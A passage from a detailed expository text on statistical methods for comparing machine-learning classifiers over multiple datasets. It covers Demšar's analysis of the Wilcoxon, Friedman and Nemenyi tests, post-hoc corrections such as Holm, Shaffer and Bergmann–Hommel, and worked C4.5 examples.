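In this example, the treatment of ties determines whether the sign test finds a significant difference. Many textbooks drop ties instead of splitting them, which leaves ten wins out of 12 and a significant result (p = 0.039). The Wilcoxon result is more robust. Without the two zero differences, T is 6.5, which is still significant because it is below the threshold of 14.

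With five datasets, neither test can reject equality at the two-sided 5% level, because even five wins out of five give a p value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

### Experiments on forty datasets

To see how the tests behave on real results, Demšar measured the accuracy of seven learning algorithms on forty UCI datasets by ten-fold cross-validation. Four were decision-tree learners, including three versions of C4.5. Two were versions of naive Bayes, which combines evidence from the features as if they were independent, and the last used the ten nearest neighbours. For each pair of algorithms, he drew ten of the forty datasets, applied the tests to the ten differences in accuracy, and repeated this a thousand times.

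He also wanted to vary how different the algorithms appeared. Dietterich had done this by damaging an algorithm, but Demšar left the algorithms alone and biased the choice of datasets. He made the probability of drawing dataset i proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−k dᵢ))

where dᵢ is the known difference in accuracy on that dataset. With k = 0, every dataset is equally likely. As k grows, the draw favours datasets on which one particular algorithm does well. If accuracy is a proportion between 0 and 1, then at k = 15 a dataset where that algorithm leads by 5 points is about twice as likely to come up as one where it trails by 5. Demšar meant this to imitate a researcher who picks problems that suit a new method, and he noted that using the formula in a real evaluation would be cheating.

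The table shows how many of the thousand draws led each test to reject equality at the 5% level, with k = 15.

| Pair of algorithms | Paired t test | Wilcoxon test | Sign test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4.5 and C4.5 with m tuned | 154 | 521 | 157 |
| C4.5 and nearest neighbours | 151 | 618 | 110 |
| C4.5 with m tuned and discretised naive Bayes | 0 | 351 | 156 |
| Other naive Bayes and nearest neighbours | 2 | 102 | 1 |
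| Discretised naive Bayes and nearest neighbours | 981 | 999 | 850 |
| Average of all 21 pairs | 361 | 635 | 310 |

The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t test for all 21 pairs. A t test on relative differences did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with an average of 347. Demšar reasoned that the t test has more power than the Wilcoxon test when its assumptions hold, so those assumptions must often fail for real datasets. He concluded that researchers should use the Wilcoxon test unless they have many datasets or good reason to expect normally distributed differences.

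The zero in the third row supports Demšar. The sign test rejected 156 times where the t test never did, even though with ten datasets it needs nine wins to reject and so has a true type I error of only 2%. One algorithm must often have won on nearly every dataset while a few extreme datasets inflated the t test's standard error. Demšar called the sign test too weak to be generally useful, but it beat the t test on seven of the 21 pairs.

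The size of the Wilcoxon test's advantage is harder to believe. In 19 of the 21 pairs, its average p value was between a third and two thirds of the t test's. Outliers could cause that, but so could using one-tailed p values for the Wilcoxon test and two-tailed ones for the t test. This second explanation is only a suspicion, because Demšar describes the Wilcoxon test with two-tailed thresholds, but the table for the sign test contains the same kind of error.

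He also measured replicability, in this case the agreement between verdicts from different draws of datasets. Bouckaert's measure put the Wilcoxon test last. It rejected equality of C4.5 and its tuned version in 521 of 1,000 draws, so two draws agreed only half the time, whereas the t test rejected in 154 and two draws agreed 74% of the time. Demšar pointed out that this penalises a test for having p values near 0.05. His own measure is

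R(p) = 1 − 2 Var(p)

and it put the Wilcoxon test first. But it favours any test whose p values are all small, whether or not they should be. Neither measure is much use for choosing a test. Demšar's practical advice, to run experiments on as many suitable datasets as possible, follows from the low agreement on Bouckaert's measure. Even that agreement is probably flattering, since two unbiased draws of ten from the same forty datasets have two or three in common on average.

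### Why he measured no type I error

More rejections are an advantage only if they are correct. Dietterich could count false positives because he had made his algorithms equally accurate. Demšar did not do this, so even at k = 0 his algorithms keep whatever real differences they have on the forty datasets.

Demšar deliberately did not measure the tests' error rates, which he called "a pointless exercise". One of his reasons was that the tests are sensitive to different kinds of difference, so there is no single correct verdict. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on 18 datasets and loses by 9 points on two. The average difference is zero, and so is t. In the Wilcoxon test, the 18 wins have an average rank of 9.5 and the two losses have 19.5 each, so T = 39. This is below the threshold of 52 for 20 datasets, so A is significantly better. That result is a false positive for someone who cares about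 average accuracy, but correct for someone who wants the algorithm that usually wins. Dietterich didn't face this problem, because all five of his tests addressed the same null hypothesis.

Demšar's other reason was that artificial data require assumptions about how real differences are distributed, which he didn't know. Anyone can make the t test fail by inventing distributions far enough from normal, but whether the test is suitable in practice depends on whether real differences are close enough to normal.

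This second reason is weaker. Demšar could have taken the real differences on each draw of ten datasets and given each one a random sign. That would make the algorithms equal by the standard of all three tests without inventing any distribution. The Wilcoxon and sign tests would automatically keep false positives within the nominal rate, but the experiment would have shown how much real outliers affect the t test. It probably would have shown too few false positives. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, simulated symmetric differences with heavy tails, and at a nominal 5% level the t test rejected about 4% of the time with samples of five and almost exactly 5% with samples of 50. Outliers of this kind reduce the t test's power but don't produce excess false positives.

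Demšar called the Wilcoxon test safer than the t test because it does not assume normality. But as a test of the average difference, it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically, and the example with 18 small wins and two large losses violates that assumption. Urbano measured how the test behaves when the true average difference is zero but the differences are skewed. He works on information retrieval, where researchers compare search systems over a set of queries much as Demšar compares algorithms over datasets.

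| Skewness | Sample size | Type I error, t test | Type I error, Wilcoxon test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 7.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 500 | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 13.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 500 | 5.4% | 99.2% |

A larger sample helps the t test, because averages become closer to normal, but it makes the Wilcoxon test worse, because the test detects the asymmetry more easily. Urbano concludes that his field should stop using the Wilcoxon test. In about a quarter of the pairs of search systems he examined, the differences had a skewness of 1 or more. The 14 differences in Demšar's C4.5 example have a skewness of about 1.1, although so small a sample gives only a rough estimate.

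These results don't overturn Demšar's advice for the studies he had in mind, because he did not want to test average differences and the distortion is probably modest with 10 or 20 datasets. But they mean a significant Wilcoxon result is evidence of a higher average score only if the differences are roughly symmetric. Skewed differences may be another reason the t test rejected less often in his experiments. If so, the Wilcoxon test's assumption failed as well.

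In the tutorial *Time for a change* (2016), Demšar and three colleagues accept that strict use of the Wilcoxon test would begin with a test for symmetry. They skip that step, as most researchers do, because it would make the procedure cumbersome and could not prove symmetry anyway. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) recommends choosing between the sign test and the Wilcoxon test by whether symmetry is plausible for the data. That is sensible, but the sign test rejects so rarely that choosing it sacrifices a lot of power when there are few datasets.

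Convention now influences the choice of test as much as these arguments do. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of time series classification datasets, notes that the t test's problems become minor with more than 30 datasets, but still advises researchers to use the Wilcoxon test "to satisfy reviewers". This advice is backwards for claims about average accuracy, because with many datasets the t test is most reliable and skew is most likely to distort the Wilcoxon test's results.

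## Demšar's recommendation for three or more classifiers

Running a Wilcoxon test on every pair of algorithms raises the risk of false positives, as it does with t tests. Demšar recommended first running an overall test of the hypothesis that all the algorithms perform equally well. If that test rejects the hypothesis, the researcher runs a post-hoc test to find which algorithms differ.

His worked example uses the same 14 datasets and adds two versions of C4.5 to the earlier comparison of plain C4.5 and the version with m tuned. One new version tunes cf, a confidence setting that controls how heavily C4.5 prunes its trees, and the other tunes both m and cf. The table gives the AUC of the two new versions and the ranks of all four on each dataset.

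| Dataset | AUC, cf tuned | AUC, both tuned | Rank, plain C4.5 | Rank, m tuned | Rank, cf tuned | Rank, both tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (sample) | 0.771 | 0.798 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.590 | 0.569 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.968 | 0.967 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contraceptive method | 0.654 | 0.657 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ionosphere | 0.886 | 0.898 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
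| Iris | 0.916 | 0.931 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.609 | 0.685 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.563 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lymphography | 0.866 | 0.875 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Primary tumor | 0.965 | 0.962 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rheumatism | 0.614 | 0.669 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | 0.975 | 0.975 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | 0.946 | 0.970 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
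| Mean rank | | | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

### Why he rejected analysis of variance

The usual overall test for scores like these is repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA). It divides the variation in the scores into variation between algorithms, variation between datasets, and a remainder. The test statistic F compares the variation between algorithms with the remainder. A large F means the algorithms' average scores differ by more than their uneven performance across datasets would explain.

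ANOVA assumes that scores are normally distributed once the average effects of algorithm and dataset are removed. It also assumes sphericity, which means that the difference in score between two algorithms has the same variance across datasets for every pair of algorithms. Demšar considered departures from normality a minor problem and violations of sphericity a more serious one. There is little reason to expect sphericity in machine learning. Two versions of C4.5 may score almost the same on every dataset, while C4.5 may do much better than naive Bayes on some datasets and much worse on others.

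Sphericity looks doubtful even among the four versions of C4.5. Across the 14 datasets, the difference between the version with m tuned and the version with both settings tuned has a standard deviation of 0.018. For plain C4.5 and the version with cf tuned, it is 0.032. This affects ANOVA's post-hoc tests more than the overall test, because they use one standard error for every pair. Here it would be 0.0069, but the first pair's own differences give 0.0049 and the second pair's give 0.0086, so a post-hoc test would be too strict with the first pair and too lenient with the second.

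Demšar did not mention that statisticians had long used corrections for violations of sphericity. Blanca, Arnau and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated*, tested two of them, the Greenhouse–Geisser and Huynh–Feldt corrections, on simulated normal data. Both reduce the degrees of freedom by a factor ε, which is 1 when sphericity holds and falls as the violation gets worse. When ε was below 0.70, the uncorrected test at the 5% level gave false positives more than 7.5% of the time. Both corrected tests had false positive rates between 2.5% and 7.5% in every condition.

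On the C4.5 data, ANOVA gives F = 4.45 with p about 0.009. The estimated ε is 0.76, and the Greenhouse–Geisser correction raises p to about 0.017. ANOVA therefore rejects equality with or without the correction, so sphericity alone isn't a strong reason to abandon it. The stronger reason is that ANOVA compares average scores over datasets, and Demšar had already argued against the t test because he doubted that such averages mean anything.

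### The Friedman test

Demšar recommended the test that the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937. It uses only the ranks. If all k algorithms are equivalent, every order is equally likely on each dataset, so each algorithm should have a mean rank near (k + 1)/2, or 2.5 for four algorithms. With N datasets and mean ranks R₁, …, R_k, the test statistic is

χ²_F = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

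The expression in square brackets equals the sum of the squared distances of the mean ranks from (k + 1)/2. The factor in front scales it so that, if the algorithms are equivalent and there are enough of them and enough datasets, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four versions of C4.5,

χ²_F = (12 × 14)/(4 × 5) × [3.143² + 2.000² + 2.893² + 1.964² − 25] = 9.28

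The 5% threshold with three degrees of freedom is 7.81, so the test rejects equality.

The chi-square approximation is too cautious, as Iman and Davenport showed in 1980. A chi-square variable has no upper limit, but χ²_F can never exceed N(k − 1), the value it takes when the algorithms finish in the same order on every dataset. Iman and Davenport's version takes this limit into account:

F_F = (N − 1)χ²_F / (N(k − 1) − χ²_F)

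The researcher compares F_F with the F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example, F_F = 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69. The threshold for 3 and 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, so the test again rejects equality, with p about 0.02. The correction makes little difference with 14 datasets, where it is equivalent to lowering the chi-square threshold from 7.81 to 7.55. With five datasets, the equivalent threshold would be 6.99.

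Neither formula corrects for ties. On the mushroom data, all four versions score 1.000, so that dataset cannot favour any of them, but both formulas treat it as if it could. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) recommends Iman and Davenport's formula and mentions an optional correction for ties. In the C4.5 example, that correction would raise χ²_F from 9.28 to 10.2.

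Each score in the table is an average over five cross-validation folds. Some versions of the Friedman test accept several observations per algorithm and dataset. Demšar warned against entering the five folds separately in these versions, because they require independent observations and the folds share training data.

To show that little is lost by using ranks, Demšar cited a comparison published in 1940, in which Friedman applied both his own test and ANOVA to 56 independent problems.

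| | ANOVA: p < 0.01 | ANOVA: p from 0.01 to 0.05 | ANOVA: p > 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friedman test: p < 0.01 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Friedman test: p from 0.01 to 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Friedman test: p > 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 28 |

At the 5% level, the Friedman test and ANOVA agree on 50 of the 56 problems. The Friedman test alone finds a difference in four, and ANOVA alone in two. At the 1% level, ANOVA rejects the null hypothesis slightly more often, in 20 problems compared with 17 for the Friedman test. These figures are good evidence that the two tests usually lead to the same conclusion. They don't show which test is more accurate, because nobody knows which problems had a real difference.

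The sphericity problem still affects the Friedman test somewhat. The test's null hypothesis is that every order is equally likely, which is a stronger condition than equal mean ranks. Suppose one of three algorithms always comes first or last, with equal probability, and the other two share the remaining places at random. All three have an expected mean rank of 2, but some orders never occur. With many datasets, a Friedman test at the 5% level would reject equality about 6% of the time. The error is small in this case because ranks, unlike scores, cannot vary without limit.

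### Comparing every pair

After the Friedman test has rejected equality, a researcher who wants to compare every algorithm with every other can use the Nemenyi test. It declares two algorithms different if their mean ranks differ by at least the critical difference

CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two mean ranks when all the algorithms are equivalent. The value of q depends on k and comes from the distribution of the largest gap among k normal variables. If the algorithms are all equivalent, the largest gap between mean ranks stays below the CD about 95% of the time, so the chance of any false positive among all the pairs is about 5%.

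In the example, the standard error is √(20/84) = 0.488 and q is 2.569, so the CD is 1.25. The largest gap in average rank, between plain C4.5 and the version with both settings tuned, is 1.179. The Nemenyi test therefore detects no differences, although the Friedman test showed that the four versions are not all equivalent. Demšar explained that post-hoc tests have less power, and that a researcher in this position can conclude only that some of the algorithms differ.

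At the 10% level, q is 2.291 and the CD is 1.12, so plain C4.5 is now significantly worse than the version with both settings tuned (a gap of 1.179) and the version with m tuned (1.143). The test finds no significant difference between the version with cf tuned and any of the others.

The same scores for plain C4.5 and the version with m tuned gave p = 0.009 in the Wilcoxon test, when Demšar compared only those two. Multiplying that p value by six, for the six pairs that four algorithms make, would raise it to 0.051. The cost of testing all pairs is therefore enough to explain why a clear result became a doubtful one, even apart from the change of test. (Procedures that use the logical relations between the pairs can recover some of the lost power.)

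The CD becomes very large when there are many algorithms and few datasets. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compared seven methods of producing explanations on six datasets. The CD was 3.68, while the largest possible gap between average ranks is 6. Reducing the CD to one rank would take 82 datasets. The paper describes the Nemenyi test as "conservative by design", and *MARS* (2026) notes that the test often misses differences when there are few datasets. But ranking seven methods with six observations would be difficult with any test.

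### Comparing each version with plain C4.5

A researcher who proposes a new algorithm usually wants to know only whether it beats each existing one, which takes k − 1 comparisons instead of the k(k − 1)/2 needed to compare every pair. Demšar called the algorithm that takes part in every comparison the control. In his example the control is plain C4.5, and the question is whether tuning improves it.

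The researcher has to choose the control before seeing the results. Someone who picks the best performer afterwards and compares it with the rest has, in effect, searched all the pairs.

For each comparison, the researcher divides the difference in mean rank by the standard error, 0.488, and looks up the result, z, in the normal distribution.

| Version compared with plain C4.5 | Gap in mean rank | z | p |
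| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both tuned | 1.179 | 2.42 | 0.016 |
| m tuned | 1.143 | 2.34 | 0.019 |
| cf tuned | 0.250 | 0.51 | 0.607 |

Demšar applied four procedures to these p values. They all aim to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, but they set different thresholds.

The **Bonferroni–Dunn** test applies the Bonferroni correction to comparisons with a control. With three comparisons, a p value must be below 0.05/3, or 0.0167, to be significant. Only the version with both settings tuned passes. The equivalent critical difference is 2.394 × 0.488 = 1.17 (the paper prints 1.16). The version with only m tuned would also have passed if it had finished half a place higher on one dataset. If the standard error were corrected for ties, the critical difference would be 1.11 and both versions would pass.

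Holm's procedure compares the p values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. Here 0.016 is below 0.0167 and 0.019 is below 0.025, but 0.607 is above 0.05. Both versions with tuned m are therefore significantly better than plain C4.5.

Holm's procedure keeps the probability of rejecting any true hypothesis at or below 5%, even though its threshold gets easier to pass after each rejection. Suppose that t of the hypotheses of equality are true. Until the procedure rejects one of them, it can have rejected only false ones, so all t remain to be tested and the threshold is at most 0.05/t. The probability that any of the t corresponding p values falls below 0.05/t is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Bonferroni–Dunn gives the same guarantee, but Holm's procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses.

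Hochberg (1988), in *A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance*, used Holm's thresholds in the opposite order. The researcher compares the largest p value with 0.05, the next largest with 0.05/2, and so on until one is below its threshold. The procedure then rejects that hypothesis and every hypothesis with a smaller p value. Here 0.607 is above 0.05 but 0.019 is below 0.025, so the result is the same as Holm's.

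Holm's and Hochberg's procedures can give different results. With p values of 0.03 and 0.04 and a significance level of 0.05, Holm's procedure rejects neither hypothesis because 0.03 is above 0.025, whereas Hochberg's rejects both because 0.04 is below 0.05.

**Hommel.** The most complicated rule comes from Hommel (1988), in *A Stagewise Rejective Multiple Test Procedure Based on a Modified Bonferroni Test*. Let the n p values in increasing order be p₁, …, pₙ. The researcher finds the largest j for which

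pₙ₋ⱼ₊ᵢ > i × 0.05/j for every i from 1 to j

and rejects each hypothesis whose p value is at most 0.05/j. If no j meets the condition, the procedure rejects them all.

With three p values, j = 3 would require p₁ > 0.0167, p₂ > 0.0333 and p₃ > 0.05. The first two conditions fail. For j = 2, p₂ would have to exceed 0.025, but it is 0.019. For j = 1, the only condition is p₃ > 0.05, which holds. The largest j is therefore 1, and the threshold is 0.05. Demšar gives the largest j as 2, which contradicts his own statement of the rule, and so uses a threshold of 0.025. The conclusion is the same, because 0.016 and 0.019 are below both thresholds.

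Hommel's procedure can be considerably more powerful than the others when there are many comparisons. In Hommel's example of ten p values, his procedure rejects three hypotheses and Holm's rejects only one, as would Hochberg's.

The extra power of Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures depends on a test that Simes proposed in 1986. Simes proved that its error rate is correct when the individual tests are independent, and simulations suggested that the test was also safe in many other cases. Comparisons with a common control aren't independent, since a poor result for the control affects all of them. Demšar preferred Holm's procedure for its simplicity, and cited a study that found only small differences between the improved methods in practice.

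Demšar also considered methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. He thought these less suitable because the researcher has to decide what rate is acceptable. This objection is weak, since choosing a family-wise error rate of 5% is the same kind of decision.

### The critical difference diagram

Demšar also introduced the critical difference (CD) diagram, which marks each algorithm's mean rank on a horizontal scale with the best on the right. A short line above the scale shows the length of the CD. Any two algorithms differ significantly under the Nemenyi test unless a thick bar joins them.

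In the diagram for the four versions of C4.5 at the 10% level, one bar joins the version with both settings tuned (average rank 1.964), the version with only m tuned (2.000) and the version with only cf tuned (2.893). A second bar joins the version with only cf tuned to plain C4.5 (3.143). No bar joins plain C4.5 to either of the two best versions.

When there is a control, the diagram instead marks an interval of one CD on either side of the control's mean rank, using the Bonferroni–Dunn value. Any algorithm outside the interval differs significantly from the control. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), for an R machine-learning package, notes that this version only allows comparisons with the control. Two algorithms on opposite sides of the interval's edge may not differ significantly from each other.

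The diagram became very popular, and Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, call it ubiquitous in research on time series classification. Many newer diagrams draw the bars from Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, partly because the Nemenyi test's result for two algorithms can depend on which others are in the study. These diagrams still place algorithms by mean rank, but they have no single critical difference. Readers have to check which test produced the bars, because in the newer diagrams the distance between two algorithms does not determine whether a bar joins them.

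A bar means that the test found no significant difference between the algorithms it joins, though it is often misread as proof that they are equally good. In the C4.5 diagram, one bar joins plain C4.5 to the version with cf tuned, and another joins that version to the one with m tuned. If bars showed equality, plain C4.5 would equal the version with m tuned, but the test found those two to be different. Demšar warned that it would be "a statistical nonsense" to say that the version with cf tuned belongs to both groups. The correct conclusion, he wrote, is that the data are insufficient to decide which one it belongs to.

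He was less careful with his next example, a comparison of six ways of scoring features for text classification on five groups of web pages. He wrote that the three best methods "seem to have equivalent performances". With six methods and five datasets, the CD at the 5% level is 3.37, and the largest possible gap between average ranks is 5. The test could have missed a gap of three ranks, so it provides almost no evidence that the three methods are equivalent.

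Showing equivalence requires a confidence interval that lies inside a margin fixed beforehand, as in Asare and colleagues' endoscopy study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same advice. Its example is a lightweight scheduling program that uses 40% less computation than a heavier one and should match the heavier one's average delay to within 2%. The interval for the difference in delay runs from −1.1% to +1.4%, which is inside the margin, so the claim of equivalence holds.

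*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach to label each comparison separable, equivalent or undetermined. A bar in a CD diagram joins both equivalent and undetermined pairs, and with few datasets most joined pairs will be undetermined. In the C4.5 example, the gap between plain C4.5 and the version with cf tuned is 0.25, plus or minus about 1.25 at the 5% level, so tuning cf could plausibly make C4.5 a full rank worse or one and a half ranks better.

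### Experiments on power

Demšar tested these procedures on the seven algorithms and forty datasets he had used for two classifiers. He again drew ten datasets at a time and biased the draw to vary how different the algorithms appeared. This time the bias depended on the difference in accuracy between C4.5 and the version of naive Bayes that divides continuous features into ranges. He reported that choosing another pair of algorithms made no practical difference.

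The Friedman test rejected equality more often than ANOVA when there was little bias, but the two gave similar results once the bias parameter k reached about 10. The Friedman test's p values varied less between draws. The two tests were about equally replicable by Bouckaert's measure, and somewhat less replicable than the tests for two classifiers. Demšar concluded that using as many datasets as possible matters even more when a study compares several algorithms.

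For comparisons of all pairs, Demšar compared the Nemenyi test with the Tukey test, its counterpart for ANOVA. He ran both on all seven algorithms but counted rejections for only two pairs, C4.5 with tuned cf against naive Bayes and against nearest neighbours. The Nemenyi test rejected equality more often.

The Dunnett test is the ANOVA counterpart for comparisons with a control. It did about as well as the rank-based procedures when differences were large, but usually did worse when they were small. Among the rank-based procedures, Bonferroni–Dunn was the least powerful and Hommel's the most, as theory predicts. Holm's and Hochberg's procedures gave practically identical results.

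Demšar acknowledged that with three or more classifiers, the advantage of the rank-based tests was not always as convincing as it had been with two. One likely reason is that the Friedman test extends the sign test rather than the Wilcoxon test. With two algorithms and no ties, χ²_F equals (wins − losses)²/N, which is the approximate form of the sign test. Neither test takes into account whether a difference is larger on one dataset than on another, and in Demšar's experiments the sign test rejected the null hypothesis far less often than the Wilcoxon test.

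Ranks carry more information when there are more algorithms, because finishing five places ahead counts for more than finishing one ahead. For normally distributed scores that satisfy sphericity, the Friedman test needs π(k + 1)/(3k) times as many datasets as ANOVA to match its power in large samples, where k is now the number of algorithms. That is 57% more datasets for two algorithms but only 20% more for seven. The experiments, which used seven algorithms, therefore suited the test better than experiments with three or four would have.

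As in the experiments on two classifiers, Demšar counted rejections without establishing which were correct. He also tested ANOVA without a correction for sphericity. The experiments are fair evidence that ranking the results rarely reduces power by much on data of this kind, but weaker evidence that it makes the test's conclusions more accurate.

Demšar's experiments may give too favourable a picture of the post-hoc tests. He reported that the post-hoc test found no significant difference after a significant Friedman test in only a few cases out of a thousand. His own C4.5 example is such a case at the 5% level. The experiments included algorithms as different as decision trees and naive Bayes, so there was usually at least one large difference to find. A researcher who compares several versions of one algorithm should expect the post-hoc test to miss differences in this way much more often.

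## Stronger and exact tests for all pairs of classifiers

Demšar gave four procedures for comparing algorithms with a control, but only the Nemenyi test for comparing every pair. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, argued that he had treated all-pairs comparisons too briefly. A review of existing methods proposes no new method to serve as a natural control, and its readers may want to know how each method compares with every other. García and Herrera thought the Nemenyi test too conservative for this. They cited recent studies that had found few significant differences with it, or had needed many datasets to get significant results, and some fields don't have many datasets.

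They recommended two stronger procedures, Juliet Shaffer's from 1986 and Bergmann and Hommel's from 1988. Both start from the usual p value for each pair and differ from the Nemenyi test only in how they correct for the number of pairs.

### Adjusted p values

García and Herrera also urged researchers to report adjusted p values. Shaffer (1995) explains in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that the adjusted p value of a hypothesis is the smallest significance level for the whole procedure at which it would be rejected. Readers can compare it directly with 0.05, or any other family-wise error rate, without knowing how many tests there were.

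With m pairs, the adjusted p value for the Nemenyi test is m times the ordinary one. (García and Herrera use this Bonferroni form of the test, which is slightly stricter than Demšar's.) For Holm's procedure, which relaxes its threshold after each rejection, the i-th smallest p value becomes

min{1, max over j ≤ i of (m − j + 1)pⱼ}

If the fifth smallest of ten p values is 0.008, the Nemenyi test adjusts it to 10 × 0.008 = 0.080 and Holm's procedure to 6 × 0.008 = 0.048. If a smaller p value has a higher adjusted value, Holm's procedure uses that value instead, because it cannot reject a hypothesis until it has rejected all those with smaller p values.

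### Shaffer's procedure

If algorithms A and B perform equally well, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. With three algorithms, the number of true hypotheses of equality can therefore be zero, one or three, but not two. With more algorithms, the possible numbers come from the different ways of dividing the algorithms into groups of equals. Each group of j algorithms contributes j(j − 1)/2 true hypotheses.

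| Four algorithms | True hypotheses out of six |
| --- | --- |
| All equal | 6 |
| Three equal, one different | 3 |
| Two separate pairs of equals | 2 |
| One pair of equals, two others different | 1 |
| All different | 0 |

Once Holm's procedure has rejected one of the six hypotheses, it divides 0.05 by 5, which allows for the other five all being true. But if one hypothesis is false, at most three can be true, so Shaffer's procedure divides by 3. The second-smallest p value then has to be below 0.0167 instead of 0.0100. Shaffer's successive divisors are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, compared with 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for Holm's.

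Shaffer's procedure controls the familywise error rate for the same reason Holm's does. Until the procedure rejects a true hypothesis, the divisor is at least the number of true hypotheses. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) derives Shaffer's procedure and several others from one general version of this argument.

For k algorithms, a recursive formula gives the set S(k) of possible numbers of true hypotheses:

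S(k) = the union over j = 1, …, k of {j(j − 1)/2 + x : x in S(k − j)}, with S(0) = S(1) = {0}

Each divisor is the largest number in S(k) still possible after the earlier rejections. For five algorithms, the divisors are 10, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1.

If two algorithms differ, a third must differ from at least one of them, but a test may reject neither equality if the data are too weak to show which one is false. Carrasco, García and colleagues (2020) write instead, in *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests*, that a test that rejects the equality of two algorithms must also reject the equality of a third with at least one of them. In Demšar's diagram at the 10% level, however, plain C4.5 differs significantly from the version with m tuned, while the version with cf tuned differs significantly from neither.

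Shaffer also proposed a stronger, dynamic version, which takes account of which hypotheses the procedure has rejected as well as how many. Donoghue, in *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups*, gives an example with seven groups. Suppose the procedure first rejects the hypothesis that groups 3 and 7 are equal, and then the hypothesis that groups 3 and 5 are equal. Group 3 could be the only group that differs from the rest, which would leave 15 true hypotheses among the other six. But if the second rejected hypothesis is that groups 1 and 4 are equal, more than one group must differ from the rest. At most 11 hypotheses can then be true, which happens when five of the groups are equal to each other and so are the remaining two.

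The gain can be larger late in the procedure. Donoghue compared 11 clustering methods, which make 55 pairs, and rejected 43 hypotheses with the ordinary Bonferroni threshold. For the next hypothesis, Holm's procedure and Shaffer's simpler version both divide the significance level by 12, but the dynamic version divides it by 8. Finding that divisor requires searching through the possible groupings at every step, and Donoghue wrote his paper to make the search manageable.

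### The Bergmann–Hommel procedure

Bergmann and Hommel's procedure uses exhaustive sets of hypotheses, which are sets whose hypotheses could all be true while all the others are false. For each set, the researcher divides 0.05 by the number of hypotheses in it. If every p value in the set is above this threshold, the procedure retains the whole set. It rejects only the hypotheses that belong to no retained set.

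The true hypotheses form one of these exhaustive sets. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that at least one of their p values falls at or below the set's threshold is at most 5%. If none does, the procedure retains the whole set and makes no type I error.

The difficulty is the number of sets.

| Algorithms | Pairs | All sets of hypotheses | Exhaustive sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 14 |
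| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 51 |
| 7 | 21 | 2.1 million | 876 |
| 9 | 36 | 69 billion | 21,146 |

García and Herrera's algorithm builds the exhaustive sets directly by repeatedly dividing the classifiers into two parts, but they describe it as computationally intensive. Every way of sorting the classifiers into groups of equal performance gives one exhaustive set, except the case in which all differ. Twelve classifiers give about 4.2 million sets, and 15 give about 1.4 billion. *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) used the procedure for up to nine classifiers and Holm's for more.

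Carrasco and colleagues present the Bergmann–Hommel procedure among the procedures for comparisons with a control, where it has no advantage over Holm's. Any combination of algorithms may equal the control, so every set of hypotheses is exhaustive and the two procedures give the same results.

### Five algorithms on thirty datasets

In their case study, García and Herrera compared C4.5, one-nearest-neighbour, naive Bayes, the rule learner CN2, and a kernel classifier, which estimates how densely each class fills the space around an example. They measured accuracy on 30 datasets by ten-fold cross-validation. The Friedman test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the five classifiers perform equally. The table gives the p values for the ten pairs.

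| Pair | p | Nemenyi, adjusted | Holm, adjusted | Shaffer, adjusted | Bergmann–Hommel, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4.5 and kernel | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Naive Bayes and kernel | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Kernel and CN2 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| C4.5 and nearest neighbour | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
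| Nearest neighbour and kernel | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Nearest neighbour and naive Bayes | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
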